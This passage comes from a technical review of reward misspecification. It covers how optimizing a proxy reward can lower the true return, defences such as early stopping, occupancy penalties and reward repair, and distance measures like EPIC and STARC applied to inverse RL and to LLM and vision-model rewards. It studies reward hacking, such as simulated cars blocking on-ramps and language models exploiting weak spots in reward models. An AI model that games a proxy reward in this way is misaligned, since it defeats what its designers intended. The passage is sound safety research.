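| Reaches the boundary | 0.47, 0.53, 0 | 0.953 | 0.947 |
| Fully optimized | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

At first, the agent mostly learns to avoid the third outcome, which is bad under both rewards. Once the third outcome's probability is zero, the agent can improve its compressed return only by replacing the first outcome with the second, which lowers the true return.

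The true return can fall only if the angle between R and R̂ is larger than the angle between R̂ and the perpendicular to the boundary. In this example the first angle is 10.4 degrees and the second is 5.2 degrees, so a fall is possible. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the gain in compressed return per unit of distance never increases along the path. The second angle therefore tends to shrink as optimization continues, which makes a fall more likely.

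A small angle between the rewards makes a fall in the true return less likely, but the return can still rise when the angle is large. For example, the compressed values (1, 0, 0) are 54.8 degrees from the true ones. An agent that optimizes them from the same start goes straight to the first outcome, and the true return rises all the way to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common these falls are in grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, mixed them in different proportions to get compressed rewards at various distances, and varied how strongly the agent optimized. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the risk for a carefully chosen compressed reward.

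Marklund and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about full optimization. In their model, most outcomes a very capable agent could bring about are much worse than the present. They give conditions under which the agent's fully optimized policy does worse than a policy chosen without any information, unless the designer's message contains impractically many bits. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities achieves valuable outcomes.

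### When to stop

An agent that knows roughly how far R̂ is from R can stop before the true return might fall. Suppose the angle between them is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the agent should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which the next step satisfies

[Ĵ(πᵢ₊₁) − Ĵ(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R̂‖

where ηᵢ is the occupancy measure of πᵢ and ‖R̂‖ is the length of the projection of R̂. The left side is the compressed return gained per unit of distance. When it drops below the right side, at least one reward function within θ of R̂ would lose from the next step.

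With θ = 10.4 degrees, the threshold in the three-outcome example is 0.14. The agent gains 0.78 per unit of distance until it reaches the boundary, but only 0.07 along it. This is below the threshold, so the agent stops at the boundary with a true return of 0.947. If the agent incorrectly uses θ = 5 degrees, the threshold falls to 0.068, so it continues along the boundary and ends with a true return of 0.9.

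The rule can also stop the agent too early. If the true values were (0.8, 1, 0), which are 5.7 degrees from the compressed ones, continuing would raise the true return to 1, but the rule would still stop the agent at 0.905.

In the experiments, early stopping prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The median loss in random environments was about 0.1%, but in grids with a cliff, a quarter of the runs lost more than 70%. Losses were smaller when θ was small, so the rule works best for a compressed goal that is already accurate.

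### Staying close to a familiar policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker kind of closeness. It requires only that R̂ and R have a positive correlation r over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Elsewhere, R̂ can be arbitrarily wrong. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short journey times as long as cars drive normally. But when the autonomous cars maximize average speed, they block the highway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moves freely while the cars trying to join it wait.

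They measure how far a policy π departs from the base policy π₀ using the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, rescaled so that each totals 1:

χ² = Σ (η_π − η₀)² / η₀

This is large when π often does things that the base policy rarely does, and infinite when π does something the base policy never does. If σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and compressed rewards under the base policy, then

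[J(π) − J(π₀)]/σ ≥ (1/r) · { [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)]/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²) }

where the returns are multiplied by 1 − γ to match the rescaled occupancy measures. To prove this, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the compressed one. The remainder is the part of R̂ that R doesn't explain, and its variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from π₀ to π changes the average remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ².

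The agent should therefore maximize Ĵ(π) minus a penalty of σ̂√(1 − r²) · √χ². The coefficient of √χ² is 0.87σ̂ when r is 0.5, 0.44σ̂ when r is 0.9, and zero when the correlation is perfect. If the gain in compressed return exceeds the penalty, the true return has improved too.

In the three-outcome example with random choice as the base policy, r is 0.98. The agent that maximizes the penalized return picks the second outcome about two-thirds of the time and the first otherwise. The theorem guarantees that its true return is at least 0.27 above the base policy's 0.633. Its true return is in fact 0.933, which is higher than under full optimization but slightly lower than with early stopping.

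The base policy has no gain and no penalty, so an agent that truly maximizes the penalized return can't do worse than the base policy, but it may not be able to do better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is an environment where some policy improves both returns but no policy gains more than its penalty.

They tested several penalties in five environments. The fourth, a language model, learned from one reward model while a larger one served as the true reward. The table gives median true returns over five runs, using the best penalty strength that they tried:

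| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

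The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty is the usual one for language models. It compares the probabilities of actions in each state, whereas the χ² penalty also accounts for which states the agent reaches. The difference matters in the insulin task, where giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For the language model, penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent, so the two columns differ only in the type of divergence.

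The χ² penalty beat the base policy in all five environments, but in the pandemic task it recovered little of what an agent could gain from the true reward. An agent without access to the true reward also couldn't choose the best penalty strength by comparing true returns.

Because the correlation uses the original rewards, shaping can change it. The two-state reward functions R₁ and R₂ express the same goal, but their correlation is only 0.71 under random actions if both starting states are equally likely. The penalty would then be 0.71σ̂ · √χ², though the agent needs none. Canonicalizing both functions with VAL first would raise the correlation to 1. However, the penalty protects against errors that a correlation misses, such as the false goal in the Mirage reward, because a policy that heads for a rarely visited place has a large χ².

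Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the lower limit on improvement with the exact worst case over all reward functions that have the given correlation with R̂. After rescaling R̂ to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the agent maximizes

r · Ĵ(π) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − Ĵ(π)²)

Because of the subtraction inside the second square root, the penalty applies only to changes in behaviour that don't raise the compressed return. In the three-outcome example, the best policy by this measure is the one where early stopping halts, which has a true return of 0.947. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than with the original penalty in all five of their test environments.

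### Repairing the compressed reward

An agent can use optimization to find errors in R̂ and then correct them, instead of limiting optimization. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction to R̂. In each round, the agent optimizes the corrected reward, a person compares the resulting behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the agent updates the correction to fit these preferences. The method favours lowering rewards that are too high over raising those that are too low, because optimization selects for overrated behaviour.

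A version of the method provably has total regret over T rounds that grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average regret per round. This matches earlier methods that learn a reward function from scratch, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features and that preferences follow a standard statistical model. It also requires the agent to explore other policies when the usual comparison would provide too little information.

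The experiments left out this extra exploration, so the regret bound doesn't cover them. A different theorem applies to the version without it, but assumes noiseless preferences and comparisons between all the trajectories the two policies can produce. Under those assumptions, if two successive rounds give the same policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy.

With preferences simulated from the true reward, the method matched or beat every alternative, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties without repair, in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks by the end of training. But in the insulin task, optimizing the repaired reward for much longer eventually lowered the true return. The repair had corrected the errors that a certain amount of optimization exposed, but further optimization exposed others.

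Repairing the compressed reward would suit an agent that compressed its goal because the full one was slow to evaluate. The agent could keep the full goal and occasionally use it to compare two trajectories. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information about the full goal, but that bit concerns behaviour that the compressed reward produces.

### What each method needs to know

| Method | Needed in advance | Guarantee |
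|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Upper limit on the angle between R and R̂, and the occupancy measures of the policies | The true return doesn't fall before the agent stops |
| Occupancy penalty | Base policy and a lower limit on the correlation under it | The true return improves if the compressed gain exceeds the penalty |
| Worst-case optimization | Base policy and the correlation under it | The best worst-case return over rewards with that correlation |
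| Reward repair | Reference policy and a source of preferences; for the √T bound, also the features that determine the true return | Average regret approaches zero, if the agent also explores |

A designer who can't write down the true reward has to guess the angle or the correlation, or estimate it from expert judgements. An agent that compresses its own goal can calculate both before discarding the original, and storing them takes only a few bits. The correlation is easier to estimate because it requires only the true and compressed rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. The angle also depends on the transition probabilities, but it bounds the loss for every policy in that environment, even those that do things the base policy never does.

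## What the distances have shown when applied

An agent that stores only its policy may later need to recover its goal, for instance when an action it relied on becomes unavailable. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover goals from behaviour, usually that of people. Skalse and Abate have used a STARC distance to work out how wrong the recovered goal can be. Other researchers have used EPIC to compare automatically produced rewards with a reference reward, and their results were mixed.

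### Goals inferred from behaviour

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a goal leads to a policy. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the value of taking the action and then acting optimally. The number β determines how strongly people favour better actions. Other common models assume that people always act optimally, or that they maximize reward plus a bonus for unpredictability.

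Suppose people follow a model g, but the algorithm assumes a model f. The algorithm observes the policy g(R) and returns a reward function R̂ for which f would produce the same policy. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if the distance between R and R̂ never exceeds ε and some side conditions hold. One is that the distance must also stay within ε when f is correct.

For the Boltzmann-rational and unpredictability models, Skalse and Abate describe every error that meets this standard. An error qualifies only if people behave exactly as f predicts for some goal within ε of their own. With ε = 0.1, that goal's canonical form can differ from that of their own goal by up to about 20% of its size. A wrong value of β is harmless, because doubling β affects behaviour the same way as doubling every reward, and the distance ignores scale. The model in which people always act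 optimally tolerates no error when ε is small, because goals that rank policies differently can share a best policy.

Errors in the discount factor are much more serious. If the assumed and actual discount factors differ at all, none of the three models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, provided that actions affect what happens next. The proof uses two goals that are nearly opposite but lead to identical behaviour, so the algorithm returns the same answer for both. By the triangle inequality, that answer is at least about 0.5 away from one of them.

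Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with three states. A person starts in s₀ and can go to s₂ directly or by way of s₁. To put numbers on this, suppose the task ends in s₂, the person's discount factor is 0.95, and the algorithm assumes 0.94:

| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from s₀ to s₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Step from s₀ to s₁ | 0 | −940 |
| Step from s₁ to s₂ | 0 | 1,000 |
| Return of the detour, γ = 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
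| Return of the detour, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 10 |

With γ = 0.94, the inferred reward makes the detour worth −940 + 0.94 × 1,000 = 0, which fits the person's behaviour perfectly. With the actual discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worth 10 and the direct route 1. An agent that optimizes the inferred reward with the actual factor therefore takes the detour, which is the worst policy under the true reward, and the STARC distance is 1. If the algorithm had assumed γ = 0.949 instead, rewards of −9,490 and 10,000 would have had the same effect.

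The same limit of 0.5 applies if the algorithm has the wrong transition probabilities, even for a single action in a single state. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it ends up to the right, upper right or lower right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for any of these rightward steps, while another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. Trying to go right has an expected reward of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If leftward steps have the opposite rewards and vertical steps have none, the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour on this grid but are opposites on a grid that isn't slippery.

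Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred goal. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between rewards of 0.01 and 0. The person picks the better option 50.25% of the time, whereas someone with the opposite goal picks it 49.75% of the time. Even after 40,000 choices, the standard error of the observed frequency is 0.25 percentage points, as large as the person's departure from an even split. An agent that rounded this policy to the nearest whole percentage would lose the preference. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring a minimum size for the rewards doesn't solve the problem. Adding 1 to both rewards, for example, makes them larger without strengthening the preference.

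These results concern the worst case. The inferred reward in the three-state example contains large numbers that almost cancel, so an algorithm that favours small or simple rewards would probably not choose it. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of reward functions, which would give a guarantee that holds with high probability if the true reward is likely to be in the set.

EPIC would have been useless for this analysis because S'-redistribution alone can turn any reward function into two versions that lead to the same behaviour but have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1. Even a correct behavioural model would therefore fail the test for every ε below 1.

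### Rewards written by language models

People often write reward functions by trial and error, and several recent systems automate the process. A language model writes reward programs, the system trains a policy on each, and the language model uses the results to revise the programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares these systems in environments with a hand-written reference reward, which the language model doesn't see.

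The study used EPIC to check whether revision brought the programs closer to the reference. It ran four methods on ten Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated robot arm does things such as opening drawers and pushing objects, and on four MuJoCo tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Each method went through five rounds of revision, and the study repeated this ten times for each task. The coverage distribution consisted of 1,024 transitions from a policy that was already good at the task.

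| | Meta-World | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the programs from the reference | About 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Distance of random rewards from the reference | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Change in distance over five rounds | Up to +0.06 | −0.10 to +0.08 |
| Rank correlation of distance with benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The programs were far closer to the reference than random rewards were. Among the programs, however, the distance barely predicted which ones would produce good policies. Correlations on individual tasks were as strong as 0.4, but some were positive and others negative.

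The coverage distribution may be partly responsible. A program can mislead an agent in situations that a competent policy never encounters, and errors there would barely affect the distance. For this reason, the Mirage reward had a distance below 0.001 with expert coverage. Recalculating the distances with transitions from the policies trained on each program would test this explanation. Leftover shaping, which Nyanhongo and colleagues found in samples with missing transitions, is a less likely cause because a program can score any transition.

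The benchmark also measures something different from the reference reward. In Meta-World, the benchmark score is the share of episodes in which the robot succeeds on at least one step, while the reference reward also gives credit for reaching and grasping along the way. Different rewards can suit such a task equally well. In the three-outcome example, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0) are 0.46 apart, but an agent that maximized either would get a perfect score on a benchmark that only recorded whether it picked the best outcome. Switching from EPIC to STARC wouldn't help, because the problem is the choice of reference.

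In some environments, the reference reward itself describes the task poorly. On two humanoid tasks outside the EPIC analysis, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% by the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies scored about as high by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. The study's training runs recorded both returns under the reference reward and benchmark scores, so one could check whether the distance predicts those returns better than it predicts the benchmark scores.

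Training could also have hidden a relationship. EPIC ignores shaping, but shaping affects how quickly an agent learns, and the agents had limited time to train. One of the four methods started each new policy from the best one so far, so a policy's score partly reflected earlier programs. The runs in the EPIC analysis also used benchmark scores to stop training early, and this affected which program each round kept.

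Finally, the data covered a narrow range. The analysis included only the best program from each round, although programs from the same round can differ greatly. In one run, policies trained on eight programs from a single round had success rates from 0% to 89%. On six of the ten Meta-World tasks, existing methods already scored close to the maximum, so the rankings there depend on small differences. Similarly, in the original maze experiment, EPIC separated good rewards from bad ones but didn't rank the good ones reliably. The much higher correlations in the comparison of 223 distances came from pairs of reward functions at many different distances, and from exact best policies instead of trained ones.

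The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether EPIC tracks regret, but better evidence against choosing among several reasonable alternative rewards by their distance from one hand-written reward.

### Rewards calculated from images

Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, report a more encouraging pattern. Their rewards come from a vision-language model, which scores how well a camera image matches a short description of the goal. They fine-tune this model using the known structure of each task instead of the true reward. In CartPole, for instance, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a mirror image of the scene should receive the same reward as the original.

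Fine-tuning lowered the EPIC distance from the true reward in all four environments. The table also shows the corresponding correlations, calculated as 1 − 2d²:

| Environment | Distance before | Distance after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.431 | 0.278 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 0.311 | 0.233 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Reach (robot arm) | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
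| ReposeCube (turning a cube) | 0.296 | 0.261 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Agents that learned from the model during fine-tuning also improved faster than agents that learned from the unmodified model.

This experiment avoided some of the problems in the reward design study. It measured distances from the task's true reward. In three environments, half the images came from a random policy and half from a policy trained on the true reward, so they showed mistakes as well as competent behaviour. For ReposeCube, the images showed the cube in 10,000 random orientations. Each comparison used two versions of the same model, whereas the reward design study compared programs that could have quite different structures.

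The evidence is still limited. Koussios and colleagues tested four environments and didn't calculate a correlation between distance and performance. Fine-tuning makes the rewards less noisy, which could separately lower the distance and speed up learning. Before the experiment, they trained the model on the true reward until agents could partly solve each task. When they started from much worse models, fine-tuning couldn't fix the policy.

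### Reward models for text

Developers usually train a language model's reward model on comparisons between pairs of responses, and they test it similarly. RewardBench, an early benchmark, measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses across about 3,000 prompts. As shown earlier, high accuracy on pairs doesn't rule out a mistake that ruins the optimized policy, so it matters whether accuracy predicts the results of training in practice.

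Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* while developing a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They trained nine copies of the same language model, each with a different reward model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the original language model wrote 16 responses, and each reward model chose the best. Training then taught each copy to favour its reward model's choice over another of the 16. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, cast 12,190 votes on responses from these copies and a few other models without knowing which model had written each one.

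A reward model's accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how people rated the language model trained with it, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models predicted almost nothing about these ratings. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings among the reward models tested, which were some of the strongest available at the time. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can exploit any weak area during training.

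With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, which tends to exaggerate the highest correlation. Their training method was a fairly favourable test for accuracy because the reward model only chose among 16 responses, and Sriraman and Block show that ranking errors do limited harm when the search is that small. Frick and colleagues note that methods with a higher risk of over-optimization may need other measures.

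A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that applies EPIC or STARC to reward models for text. One obstacle is that there is no true reward to compare a model against, since a human vote only shows which of two responses somebody preferred. Researchers could use questions whose answers a program can check. Preference Proxy Evaluations contains 2,555 such prompts with 32 responses each, although the labels only distinguish right from wrong. This obstacle does not arise when a developer compresses a large reward model into a small one, because the large model's scores can serve as the true reward.

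A distance for text also needs a coverage distribution. Responses from the original language model are easy to collect, but training can make very rare responses common. As in other environments, covering those responses would require training the model first.

The distance must also ignore differences between prompts. The usual training method for reward models depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes nothing. If we treat the prompt as the starting state and the response as a single action, this addition is a form of potential shaping. It can completely hide a disagreement, as in these made-up scores:

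| | Prompt A, response 1 | Prompt A, response 2 | Prompt B, response 1 | Prompt B, response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second reward model | 9.5 | 10.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

For both prompts, the models rank the responses in opposite order, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98, which gives a Pearson distance of only 0.10. Subtracting each model's average score for each prompt makes the two models' scores exact opposites, with a distance of 1.

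This subtraction is the same as VAL for a task that ends after one response, if the policy is the language model that wrote the responses. EPIC would be less suitable because it averages over actions drawn without regard to the state, so its averages would include scores for responses written for unrelated prompts. With 32 responses per prompt, the standard error of each average is about 18% of the standard deviation of the scores. Frick and colleagues' nine reward models, and the votes on the language models trained with them, could provide a first test of whether such a distance predicts the results of training better than accuracy does.
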